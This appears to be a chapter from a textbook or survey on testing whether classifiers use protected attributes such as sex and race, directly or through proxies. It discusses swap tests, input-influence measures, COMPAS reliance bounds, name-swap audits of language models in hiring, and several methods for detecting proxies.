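A classifier uses a protected attribute directly if changing only the entry for that attribute can change its output. If the attribute has its own column, anyone who can query the classifier can check this with a swap test. To test for use of sex, for example, the tester changes only that entry in a real application and compares the two decisions. Repeating this for every applicant shows how many decisions depend on the entry and which sex they favour.

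### Swapping in both directions

Suppose a bank runs the test on 1,000 applicants and counts the decisions that change.

| Applicants | Refused, but approved after the swap | Approved, but refused after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 women | 40 | 5 |
| 500 men | 4 | 30 |

The entry for sex decides the outcome for 79 applicants. Being a man helps in 70 of these cases (40 + 30), and being a woman helps in the other nine. The bank should report both numbers, because a classifier that favours men for car loans and women for mortgages could have a difference of zero and still use sex in hundreds of decisions.

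Testing only one group can miss direct use. Suppose a loan classifier gives men five extra points and approves anyone with at least 60. If every man in the sample has 70 or more, changing the men's entries to "female" changes none of their decisions. Only women who scored between 55 and 59 would get a different decision if their entries were changed to "male". Recording the scores as well as the decisions helps, because every man's score falls by five points after the swap.

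A fixed baseline can't replace the swap, because no value of sex or race is neutral, and the test would show no effect for anyone whose real value matched the baseline. The average isn't neutral either. If the bank codes women as 0 and men as 1, and half of its applicants are men, the average is 0.5, but a decision tree that splits the column at 0.5 still treats that value as either a woman's or a man's. A blank entry makes sense only if some people left the question blank in the training data, and then it represents people who decline to answer.

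Drawing replacement values from the population also avoids the need for a neutral value, and it is more convenient than swapping for an attribute with many values, such as age. But the measured effect then depends on how common each group is, whereas the effect of a swap does not. If race has five categories, there are 20 possible swaps, and averaging them could hide a penalty that falls on one group.

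Swapping one entry can create an impossible combination of values. In a census table, for example, changing a man's sex to female may leave the record listed as a husband in another column, and the classifier's output for that record may be a poor guide to how it treats real women. The tester can change both entries together, but the result then measures the classifier's use of both columns.

### Quantitative input influence

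Datta and colleagues built a family of measures on the same idea, using draws from the population in place of swaps. The tester first chooses a quantity $Q$ that describes the classifier's behaviour, such as the share of women it approves. The influence of input $i$ is the change in that quantity when random values replace the real ones:

$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

Here $X$ is a real case, and $X_{-i}U_i$ is the same case with input $i$ replaced by a value drawn independently from the population. For one person, $Q$ can be the probability of getting the label that the classifier gave them. The influence of sex is then the probability that replacing their sex with a value drawn this way would change that label.

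The researchers trained four kinds of classifier to predict high incomes from US census data and a history of arrests from a survey of young people. For each task, they trained each kind once with sex as an input and once without it. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four kinds.

| | Income | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Average influence of sex, as an input | 0.012 to 0.044 | 0.109 to 0.149 |
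| Average influence of sex, not an input | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation of sex with the output, as an input | 0.213 to 0.220 | 0.247 to 0.265 |
| Correlation of sex with the output, not an input | 0.215 to 0.218 | 0.253 to 0.260 |

The influence measure can show whether a classifier uses the column, but the correlations can't, because they are almost the same in both conditions. Deleting the column barely reduced the association between the predictions and sex.

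These influences are smaller than the results of a swap test would be, because a random draw often returns the person's own sex. About 67% of the people in the census data are men. If swapping changes the label for a share $c_m$ of men and $c_w$ of women, the average influence is

$$0.67 \times 0.33 \times (c_m + c_w).$$

For logistic regression on incomes, the influence was 0.036, so $c_m$ and $c_w$ add up to about 0.16. A swap would therefore change the label for about 8% of each sex on average, more than twice the share a reader might infer from the reported influence.

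Changing one input at a time also misses decisions that depend on several. Among 19,537 people in the income data, more than half had no single input whose replacement could change their label. Datta and colleagues therefore define the influence of a set $S$ in the same way, drawing all the inputs in $S$ together from one random person:

$$\iota(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S).$$

The contribution of sex to a set $S$ of features is $\iota(S \cup \{\text{sex}\}) - \iota(S)$, and averaging this contribution over all orders in which the features can be added gives the Shapley value of sex. One man in the survey had no history of drug use or smoking, but a classifier predicted that he had been arrested. His race, age and sex had the largest Shapley values. In the census data, a 23-year-old from Vietnam with large capital gains was predicted to have a low income. His marital status, family relationship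 and education mattered most to that prediction, though he might have blamed his ethnicity.

The quantity can also be a gap between two groups. For a protected group $G$ and a classifier $c$, it is

$$Q_{\text{gap}} = \big|P(c = 1 \mid X \in G) - P(c = 1 \mid X \notin G)\big|.$$

In one income classifier, randomising sex narrowed the gap in predictions between men and women by about 7 percentage points, but randomising marital status narrowed it by about 9. In an arrest classifier, randomising race narrowed the racial gap by only about 1 point, and randomising drug history widened it by about 8. Drug history correlates with race, but using it made the predictions more equal. An auditor who assumed that every correlated input widens the gap would have wrongly recommended removing drug history.

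Datta and colleagues also tested the measure on discrimination they introduced themselves. They assigned people random postcodes, selected a share of those postcodes, and made the classifier reject everyone in the protected group who had one of the selected postcodes. The influence of the protected attribute rose almost in proportion to that share.

### Bounds across many accurate models

Auditors can run these tests only on a classifier they can query. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending, is proprietary, but its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. Fisher and colleagues used these scores to estimate how much COMPAS could be relying on race and sex.

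Their approach is to study every model that predicts the scores well. They start with a reference model and a class of models, and keep every model in the class whose expected loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than a chosen margin, $\epsilon$. They then find the lowest and highest model reliance among the models in this set. Model reliance is the factor by which scrambling a feature multiplies a model's loss. One analyst's model might use race heavily while an equally accurate one ignores it, and the range between these two values covers both models.

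The data covered 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian. The models were flexible regressions that predicted the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether defendants reoffended. Fisher and colleagues fitted the reference model to 500 cases, used the other 2,873 to estimate reliance, and set $\epsilon$ to 10% of the reference procedure's cross-validated loss.

| Features scrambled together | Reference model | All accurate models | 95% confidence interval |
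|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Scrambling race and sex raised the prediction error of every accurate model in the class by at most 56%, while scrambling the other three features raised it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play between no role and a modest role in the scores.

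Applying this to COMPAS requires assuming that the set contains a model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded proxies for them. The data can't confirm this assumption. In simulations, the intervals remained reliable when the chosen models were moderately wrong about the shape of the relationship. They failed when the models were badly wrong, mostly because no accurate model in the class relied on the inputs to the right degree.

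The interval also can't establish direct use, since it starts at 1.00, which means no reliance. COMPAS is known not to take race as an explicit input. The result also depends on which features are scrambled. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior convictions may partly stand in for race, because arrest rates differ between groups for reasons other than crime. Their analysis counts any such effect under the other three features.

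### Names and pronouns in hiring tests

A résumé has no field for sex or race, but a pronoun such as "she" states the applicant's sex. A name only suggests it, so a test that changes names falls between a test of direct use and a test of proxies. Social scientists have long tested employers this way, by sending them identical applications under different names.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give the swap test a general definition for documents. Let $T(x, m)$ and $T(x, f)$ be versions of application $x$ edited to present a man and a woman. For a model $h$, the average effect is

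$$\text{bias}_T(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(T(X, m)) - h(T(X, f))\big].$$

The definition does not specify what the editing should change. Isley and colleagues used a language model to alter pronouns, titles, words such as "son" and "daughter", gendered occupations and organisations such as sororities. They also replaced each applicant's name with another name from the same country.

They applied the test to 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. To create a known bias, they raised men's scores by an average of $b$ points and lowered women's by the same amount. They then trained models to predict the altered scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. The models had no gender column, but the embeddings distinguished men from women almost perfectly. The expected swap effect was

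$$\text{bias}_T = -0.67 + 2b \times 0.912,$$

where 0.912 is how much the editing changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. With $b = 1$, presenting the same applicant as a man adds about 1.2 points. The measured effects matched the formula closely.

The effect of −0.67 was measured with no added bias, and it favours women. It almost disappeared when the model had more information about applicants' past performance, which suggests that the admissions officers had not favoured women. The model had probably been using gender to make up for missing information. A swap effect is therefore evidence about the model and doesn't show that the people whose decisions it learned from were biased.

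Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite a candidate to a phone screen. The test used 24,024 pairs per model, and a further test of gender used 48,048. The table shows the differences in callback rates for five of the models, in percentage points.

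| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, was the only one to favour White or male candidates significantly. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large American employers. Every later model either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women, at 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage caused the reversal, but they didn't test this. A single model from 2023 is also weak evidence about its generation.

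The gaps also understate how often names mattered. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, with 953 favouring the White name and 443 the Black name. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 3,643 pairs (15%). Its gap of 3.01 points means about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and about 1,460 the White name. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model might react to any change of name. Comparing two White names in the same way would show how often that happens.

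### Effects that depend on the question

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the opposite pattern for gender in salary estimates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and left the work history, education and skills unchanged. Five language models estimated a salary for every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the difference was \$899.

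Besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in their descriptions of the candidate, with adjectives such as "decisive" in men's résumés and words such as "empathetic" in women's. In a further experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models, Keita and colleagues separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the candidate's name, title and pronouns. With the descriptions held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the total gap. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate for all four models in both roles, so much of the main result comes from the descriptions rather than from the models responding to the candidate's gender.

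Both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, but they asked different questions and used different cues, so their results don't contradict each other. A model could favour women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them, perhaps because it has learned from real pay differences. An auditor who tests only one output can't assume that the others follow the same pattern.

The form of the question can also affect the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports a preregistered test by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Without that correction, 36 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce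 about two false positives even if names had no effect. Asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results by almost as much as the names did. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to a hiring task produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias.

### Does a new name change only the attribute?

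A tester can change the entry for race in a table without changing anything else, but Keita and colleagues cite evidence that names also signal education, income and citizenship. A model that treats two names differently may therefore be responding to social class. Similarly, changing "Mr." to "Mrs." changes the gender but also reveals that the person is married. In their experiment, this extra information affected the salary estimates of only one model, GPT-3.5.

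Using many names prevents one unusual name from deciding the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives men and women of the same race the same surnames. It treats the group labels as shorthand for what the names signal, not as anyone's true race. But averaging can't remove a signal that most of the names in a group share. If the distinctively Black names also suggest lower incomes than the White ones, the average still mixes the effects of race and income. The tester could choose names that suggest similar incomes, or state each candidate's background in the application so that the name adds less information about it.

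A name may also fail to convey the attribute. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested how well two sizes of the language model Gemma-2 matched names with racial groups. The larger was right 94.9% of the time and the smaller 61.8%. If the smaller model shows no racial gap in a hiring test, it may have failed to link many of the names to a group. Keita and colleagues checked whether four models recognised the group in each version of their test material. The models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the White ones. For the rest, they usually answered that they couldn't tell. The study's comparisons with White candidates may therefore be closer to comparisons with candidates of unstated race.

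Changing more cues makes the attribute clearer but can also change other things about the applicant. Keita and colleagues signalled ethnicity partly through memberships and languages, and an employer might value a second language for its own sake. Changing only the name leaves other evidence in place, such as dialect or attendance at a women's college, so a model may receive contradictory cues and respond less strongly than it would to a real applicant. Testing each cue separately and then all of them together shows how much the result depends on which cues are changed.

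### Masking identity words

In other kinds of text, the concern is that a classifier reacts to words about a group. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined a classifier that flags toxic comments. The classifier gave an 88% probability of toxicity to a friendly remark that people in a certain city don't judge you for being gay.

To find out how widespread the problem was, they used integrated gradients to score the words in comments that the classifier had labelled toxic. They averaged each word's scores and took the top 400. As a check, they deleted the top words from the test comments, and accuracy fell markedly. ChatGPT then labelled 93 of the 400 words as referring to protected attributes. Two experts counted 72 and 66, but only nine were in a dictionary from earlier research. An auditor who masked only the words in that dictionary would have missed most of the words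 that referred to protected attributes.

Greco and colleagues then removed the 93 words from the training comments and trained a new classifier. Its top 400 words included 40 protected words, and accuracy improved slightly. Only 21 of the 40 came from the original list; the other 19 were new to the top 400. The procedure reduced the problem, but it compares two classifiers and doesn't measure how much the original one depended on any particular word. The count also gives a word that barely reaches the top 400 the same weight as one that determines many labels.

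Testing the original classifier requires changing the comments it receives. The simplest change is to replace "gay" with a mask symbol, but missingness bias could produce part of the effect. Replacing it with "straight" keeps the sentence natural and tests more clearly whether the classifier treats the two groups differently. Words with more than one meaning need more care, since masking every "black" would also change comments about black coffee.

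### Covering or editing part of an image

Information about sex, age or race may be spread over a whole photograph or medical scan. Covering a face hides signs of the person's sex, but also their expression and signs of their age. If the classifier's output changes, the test can't show which of these it was using. If the output stays the same, the classifier may have used the person's clothes or build instead.

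Covering part of an image can itself change a classifier's output, as it did with Sridhar and colleagues' brain scan. Suppose a tester covers the breast tissue in a chest X-ray to find out whether a diagnosis depends on the patient's sex. If the diagnosis changes, that is weak evidence that it depends on sex, unless covering other regions of the same size has less effect.

Editing the picture to change the person's apparent sex avoids blank patches and is closer to swapping the attribute than removing it. But an image generator that turns a man's face into a woman's may also add make-up, lengthen the hair or make the skin look younger. The tester can run the picture through the same generator without changing the person's sex, which shows how much of the effect comes from the editing itself. That control doesn't detect changes that occur only when the generator alters sex, so someone still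 has to inspect the edited pictures.

### What a null result leaves open

If no decision changes in a complete set of swaps, the classifier didn't use the column directly for those people. It may still use proxies, as did the classifiers that Datta and colleagues trained without sex as an input, so proxies need separate tests. Text can also contain proxies. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research showing that identity remains detectable in the prose of résumés after the names are removed. Developers can also build models that pass such tests while still using the attribute.

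A null result is also less reliable when the data is poor. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two classifiers, one predicting reoffending and the other public health insurance coverage. They measured gaps between racial groups and didn't run swap tests, but a swap test needs the same complete records. For each classifier, they calculated the gap from good data, with a 95% confidence interval, and then repeated the audit with worse data.

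When Zaccour and colleagues removed columns before querying the classifier, the loss of a single important column could mislead the auditor. With six of the less important columns missing from the insurance data, at most 5% of the estimates fell inside the original interval. Where the true gap was large, missing columns pushed the estimates towards zero and hid the disparity. Removing values only from the disadvantaged group's records also made large gaps look smaller, but it could create an apparent gap where there was almost none. The researchers produced the large gaps artificially, by reassigning people's race according to the classifier's predictions, so the exact error rates may not carry over to real audits.

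Missing columns would affect a swap test similarly. If an auditor doesn't have the applicants' incomes and fills in the average for everyone, most applicants' scores may end up far from the approval threshold. Swapping sex would then change few decisions, even if it would change many with the real incomes.

Organisations sometimes offer synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records without describing real people. In the simulations, synthetic records hid gaps between groups so consistently that Zaccour and colleagues advise against using them in fairness audits. One generator, PrivBayes, made the groups look equal whether the true gap was small or large. Tables of outcomes by group, with a little random noise added to protect privacy, showed the gaps accurately when the samples were large enough. But an auditor can't run a swap test on these tables, because the test requires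 individual records and permission to query the classifier.

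## Testing for indirect use through proxies

If a bank deletes the sex column from its records, its classifier will pass any swap test, because there is no entry to swap. Its decisions may still correlate strongly with sex. In the experiments on quantitative input influence, deleting the column barely changed the correlation between the predictions and sex.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, show one way that information about a deleted feature can survive in another column. They used Adult, a set of about 48,000 US census records labelled by whether each person earned more than \$50,000 a year, and treated a high predicted income as an approved loan. They deleted the sex column and trained a decision tree on the rest. The tree split first on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

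With enough inputs, some combination will usually predict any protected attribute, so the bank probably can't remove every proxy by also deleting relationship status and other suspicious columns. Banning all inputs that could form such a combination would rule out most trained models.

### Carrying the attribute and influencing the output

Datta and colleagues look at the individual steps in a model's calculation. A step counts as proxy use if its result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), applies the same two conditions to restrictions on the use of private information.

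Both conditions are necessary. A column can reveal sex perfectly and have no effect on a model that doesn't use it. A model can also use a revealing column without using what it reveals. Suppose a bank's applicants come equally from four postcodes, two entirely white and two entirely Black. A model that approves only applicants from the two white postcodes uses postcode as a proxy for race. If it instead approved applicants from one white and one Black postcode, it would still use postcode, but its decisions would be unrelated to race.

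To tell these cases apart, Datta and colleagues measure association in both directions:

$$d(X, Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X, Z)}.$$

Here $X$ is the result of the step, $Z$ is the protected attribute, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The association is 1 if $X$ and $Z$ determine each other and 0 if they are independent. The full postcode determines race, but knowing race leaves one bit of uncertainty about the postcode, so the association is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$. The association is 1 for the split between white and Black postcodes and 0 for the split that puts one of each on either side.

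Applying quantitative input influence to the step's result, instead of to an input, measures the step's influence. In the model that approves only white postcodes, replacing one person's result with a random person's changes the decision half of the time, so the influence is 50%.

Examining the separate steps of a decision can expose a scheme that comparing approval rates would miss. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that hides its use of race by offering loans to people who don't much want them. In one version, the bank approves applicants from white postcodes who strongly want a loan and applicants from Black postcodes who don't. If half of each group strongly wants a loan, both groups have an approval rate of 50%. The final decision then has no association with race, but the step that separates the postcodes has an association of 1 with race and an influence of 50% on the decision.

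A test on real data gave a milder result. A decision tree trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, without the sex column, had an association with sex of only 0.005. The split at its root, on whether the applicant was unemployed, had an association of 0.020. Both numbers are small, and a lender could defend the use of unemployment as relevant to repayment. Datta and colleagues' procedure lists the proxy uses, and people decide which are acceptable.

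The procedure requires access to the program, and its results depend on how the program is written. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- A model uses the attribute if changing the attribute's entry can change the output.
- Replacing an input with a formula that always reproduces it doesn't end the use.
- Adding or dropping an input that has no effect makes no difference.
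- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute doesn't use it.

A small example shows the conflict. Let $Z$ be a person's group, coded 0 or 1, and let $C$ be a coin toss recorded for each person. Let $Y$ be 1 when $Z$ and $C$ differ, and 0 otherwise. A model outputs 1 when $Y$ and $Z$ differ, so changing only the entry for $Z$ changes the output, and the model uses $Z$. If we replace $Y$ with the formula that computes it from $Z$ and $C$, the two appearances of $Z$ cancel and the output is just $C$. $Z$ then has no effect, so the bank can drop it. Neither replacing $Y$ nor dropping $Z$ was supposed to end the model's use of $Z$, but the model's only remaining input is the coin toss.

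A definition based on the program's text avoids the contradiction, but a developer could rewrite the program to hide a proxy. Datta and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to do this. Their software also examines one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Datta and colleagues wrote in 2017 that US discrimination cases follow one of two frameworks. Disparate treatment is the intentional, direct use of a protected attribute for a prohibited purpose. A disparate impact case begins with significantly different outcomes for different groups, however they arose. The parties then argue over what caused the difference and whether business necessity excuses it. The corresponding UK term for discrimination through correlated features is indirect discrimination.

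A swap test is relevant to disparate treatment because it shows whether the attribute itself changes decisions, although it can't show intent. Comparing approval rates is relevant to the first step of a disparate impact case. Proxy tests are relevant mainly to the next step, because they can help trace the difference in rates to a particular feature. A bank has a better claim to business necessity if the gap in its approval rates comes from applicants' debts than if it comes from the word "husband".

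People disagree about whether using a proxy counts as disparate treatment. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, describes disparate treatment as the use of demographic information or proxies for it to make decisions. By this description, a tree that splits applicants by relationship status might count as disparate treatment even though its data has no sex column. A proxy test can provide evidence under either view, but it can't settle which one applies.

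### Obscuring the attribute in every column

An auditor who can't read a model's code can still test whether it uses an attribute indirectly, by changing the data and querying the model again. Adler, Falk and colleagues alter all the other columns just enough that they no longer reveal the attribute (*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, 2016). If the model's outputs then change, it was using that information, whichever columns it came from.

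For a numerical column, the auditor ranks people within each group and gives everyone at the same rank the same new value, which is the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, this is the midpoint. Suppose a bank has four male and four female applicants with these incomes, in thousands of dollars:

| Rank within group | Men | Women | New value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 20 | 25 |
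| Second lowest | 40 | 26 | 33 |
| Second highest | 50 | 34 | 42 |
| Highest | 60 | 40 | 50 |

The bank's model approves anyone with an income of at least 38. With the real incomes, it approves three men and one woman. With the new incomes, it approves two men and two women, because one man's income falls from 40 to 33 and one woman's rises from 34 to 42. Six of the eight decisions stay the same, a consistency of 0.75, so the indirect influence of sex is 0.25. A swap test would have found no influence, because the model's only input is income.

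The median method breaks the link between income and sex but keeps the order within each group, so a high earner still has a higher income than a low earner of the same sex. Shuffling the incomes would also have broken the link, but it would have destroyed all the other information in them. Adler and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the median method also changes the values as little as possible. A similar procedure works for columns of categories.

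The test used 6,000 simulated cases, split equally between two classes. Column A held each case's number, column B held twice that number, and column C held its negative. A decision tree learned to separate the classes perfectly using only column A. The table shows the tree's accuracy after a column is shuffled, as in a method by Henelius and colleagues, and after a column is obscured.

| Column tested | Accuracy after shuffling | Accuracy after obscuring |
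|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random numbers | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shuffling correctly shows that the tree reads only column A. Obscuring shows that the tree depends on information that B and C also contain, which is what an auditor wants to know if B is a protected attribute and A is a proxy for it.

Shuffling sex or race did not change a decision tree's predictions on the Adult data, but obscuring sex changed 13% of them and obscuring race changed 8%. Not all of these changes are evidence of proxies. In the simulation, obscuring the column of random numbers reduced accuracy by four points, partly because the numbers identify individual cases. In the Adult data, obscuring a sampling weight, which has no obvious connection with income, changed 17% of the predictions, more than obscuring sex did. The procedure divides a numerical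 feature into many bins and equalises the other columns across all of them, so small chance differences between bins may change many values. The random-column control for shuffling would also help here if the random column had the same categories as the protected attribute.

Because the method changes each column separately, it can also create impossible records, such as one whose relationship status contradicts its marital status.

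The procedure can also miss information about group membership that columns reveal only in combination. Suppose a form has two yes-or-no questions. Everyone in one group gives the same answer to both, everyone in the other gives different answers, and half of each group says yes to each question. Each column has the same distribution in both groups, so the procedure changes nothing. A model that approves people with matching answers would approve all of one group and none of the other, but the audit would detect no influence. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that working column by column can't guarantee full removal. The auditor can check by training a flexible classifier to predict the group from the altered data. If it succeeds, some of the information remains.

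The method does work on the bank that used equal approval rates to hide its use of race. Obscuring race makes the postcode unrelated to race, which changes about half of the decisions without changing either group's approval rate.

### Retraining without a suspect feature

Another way to examine a suspected proxy is to remove it, train a new model and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (Little, Navarro and colleagues, 2026), the score for feature $j$ is

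$$\rho(j) = h(f_{-j}) - h(f),$$

where $f$ is a model trained on all the features, $f_{-j}$ is one trained without feature $j$, and $h$ measures bias, for example as the difference in approval rates. A negative score means that the bias was smaller without the feature.

The paper also proposes a permutation score. Little and colleagues shuffle the column and then train a new model on the shuffled data, whereas Breiman's permutation importance keeps the original model. Both of the paper's scores therefore compare separately trained models and don't isolate how an existing classifier uses a column.

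In a simulation with ten features, the first five affected the outcome and the first two were also correlated with the protected attribute. Both scores were strongly negative for those two. On the Adult data, with "husband", "wife" and the other relationship categories as separate columns, "Relationship: Husband" had the most negative removal score. Hours worked per week also had a negative score, but was important for accuracy too. The score can't show whether the models used hours as a sign of sex, or whether hours help to predict income and men in the data work longer hours.

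A score near zero is harder to interpret because the classifier can use another proxy in place of the removed column, as it can use year of birth in place of age. If two columns carry the same information about sex, each can score zero when removed alone, even though removing both might close the gap.

The "husband" result partly avoids this problem because Little and colleagues trained 2,000 small random forests, each on a random 20% of the people and 20% of the columns. They then compared the average bias of all the forests with that of the forests that lacked the "husband" column. Any given substitute for "husband" was missing from about four-fifths of those forests, so they often couldn't use it instead. However, the score is an average over forests that each used about 19 of the 96 columns, and a lender would probably use a model trained on all of them. The scores are most useful to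 a bank looking for a new model with a smaller disparate impact.

### Whether the explanations reveal the group

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model unchanged and tests its explanations. The tester calculates Shapley values for each person's prediction and trains a second classifier, the inspector, to predict the person's group from those values. If the inspector does better than chance on new people, the features contribute differently to predictions for the two groups.

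The AUC measures the inspector's success. It is the probability that the inspector gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Mougan and colleagues say that a model achieves equal treatment if its explanations are independent of the protected attribute. Since Shapley values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, this independence also guarantees demographic parity.

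This test has the advantage of not flagging a model for columns that reveal the protected attribute if the model does not use them. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, one of three features was correlated with the protected attribute, but the outcome depended only on the other two. An inspector trained on the features could predict the group and so gave a false positive. The AUC of the inspector trained on the explanations stayed close to 0.5. When the outcome did depend on the correlated feature, this inspector's AUC rose with the correlation.

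Checking only the protected attribute's own Shapley value isn't enough, because it can be zero even when decisions based on the model's score differ between groups. Suppose the score equals a feature that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and a person's group is the square of that feature, 1 or 4. The model doesn't use the group as an input, so marginal replacement gives the group a Shapley value of zero. Conditional replacement does too, because the average score is zero in both groups. Yet if a bank approves people with scores above 1.5, it approves half of group 4 and nobody in group 1.

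Equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity. An employer might add up two test results, with one group tending to do well on the first test and badly on the second, and the other group doing the opposite. If the totals have the same distribution in both groups, the inspector can still tell the groups apart, and Mougan and colleagues count this as unequal treatment. The employer could reasonably answer that it applied the same formula to everyone. A high AUC shows that features which affect the output differ between the groups, but this is far from enough to show disparate treatment in the legal sense.

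The same caution applies to their results on US census data. For pairs of racial groups, an inspector could better identify which group a person belonged to from the explanations than from the predicted incomes alone, and education contributed heavily to this. Some improvement was to be expected, because the explanations contain the prediction and additional information. The result may reflect differences in schooling that the model used to predict income, and the test can't determine whether that use is justified.

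A null result also doesn't prove that the Shapley values contain no information about the group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a thesis that reprints the paper, gives an example with two independent yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0. The model subtracts one from the other, and the group depends on whether they match. The two features' Shapley values together determine the group, but neither reveals it alone. The inspectors in the main experiments were logistic regressions, which use a weighted sum of the Shapley values. No weighted sum can separate matching from non-matching features, so the AUC would be 0.5. A more flexible inspector could find the pattern.

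Even a perfect inspector would miss the bank's hidden use of race. With marginal replacement, postcode and interest in a loan each score +0.25 for every approved applicant and −0.25 for every refused one. Half of each racial group is approved, so an applicant's scores don't indicate their race.

### How strongly a column reveals a group

Sharma's test starts from the data and looks for any value, or range of values, where a group is overrepresented. Suppose a column is 0 for almost everyone and 1 for a few people, all from the same minority. Its correlation with the group may be low because almost everyone has the same value, but a model could still use it to single out those few people.

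The test divides a column into regions, such as categories or tenths of the range, and calculates the group's share in each. It flags the column if any share reaches a threshold $T$. A single threshold for all groups would be much harder for small groups to reach, so Sharma fixes the strength of evidence instead. The Bayes factor $B$ is how many times more common a region is among members of the group than among everyone else. If the group's share of the whole population is $\pi$, the threshold is

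$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}.$$

With $B = 19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the population and 83% for one that makes up a fifth. Using a 95% threshold for every group would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for a group that makes up 3% of the population.

On the Adult data, with $B = 19$, the test flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women, since almost everyone with those labels was of that sex. It also flagged several countries of birth for racial groups. It did not flag "married" for men because the Bayes factor was only 3.8, even though 89% of the people in the main married category were men, compared with 67% overall. A bank that deleted relationship status because of this test would keep marital status, which a new model could use instead.

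The result can depend on the choice of $B$. In census data from California, Sharma flagged education as a proxy for people recorded as "some other race", who made up 11.7% of the sample. The lower estimate of this group's share among people without a high-school diploma was 29%, just above the 28% threshold for $B = 3$. With $B = 19$, the threshold would have been 72%, and education would not have been flagged.

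None of these calculations involves a classifier. The test measures what Sharma calls proxy capacity, which is how well a column could stand in for the group, so the result is the same whether or not a model relies on the column. In Datta and colleagues' terms, it tests for association but not influence. A lender can use it to choose which columns to examine before training, but a flagged column isn't evidence that any decision depended on it.

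Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged column instead of deleting it. A second model calculates a correction from a person's other features and adds it to the original value:

$$x_{\text{adj}} = x_p + g(x_o),$$

where $x_p$ is the flagged value, $x_o$ the other features and $g$ the correction. In the California data, one version of the adjustment brought the group's highest estimated share down from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added.

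This makes the column by itself reveal less about the group, but the lender's model also receives $x_o$. A model flexible enough to learn $g$ could subtract the correction and recover the original value, so the adjusted data as a whole contain as much information about the group as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method covers only single features, and that several features that each pass the test can still together reveal the group.

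Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The formulas are easy to check, but the company has an interest in the idea that lenders can adjust a proxy and keep using it.

### When race is a guess

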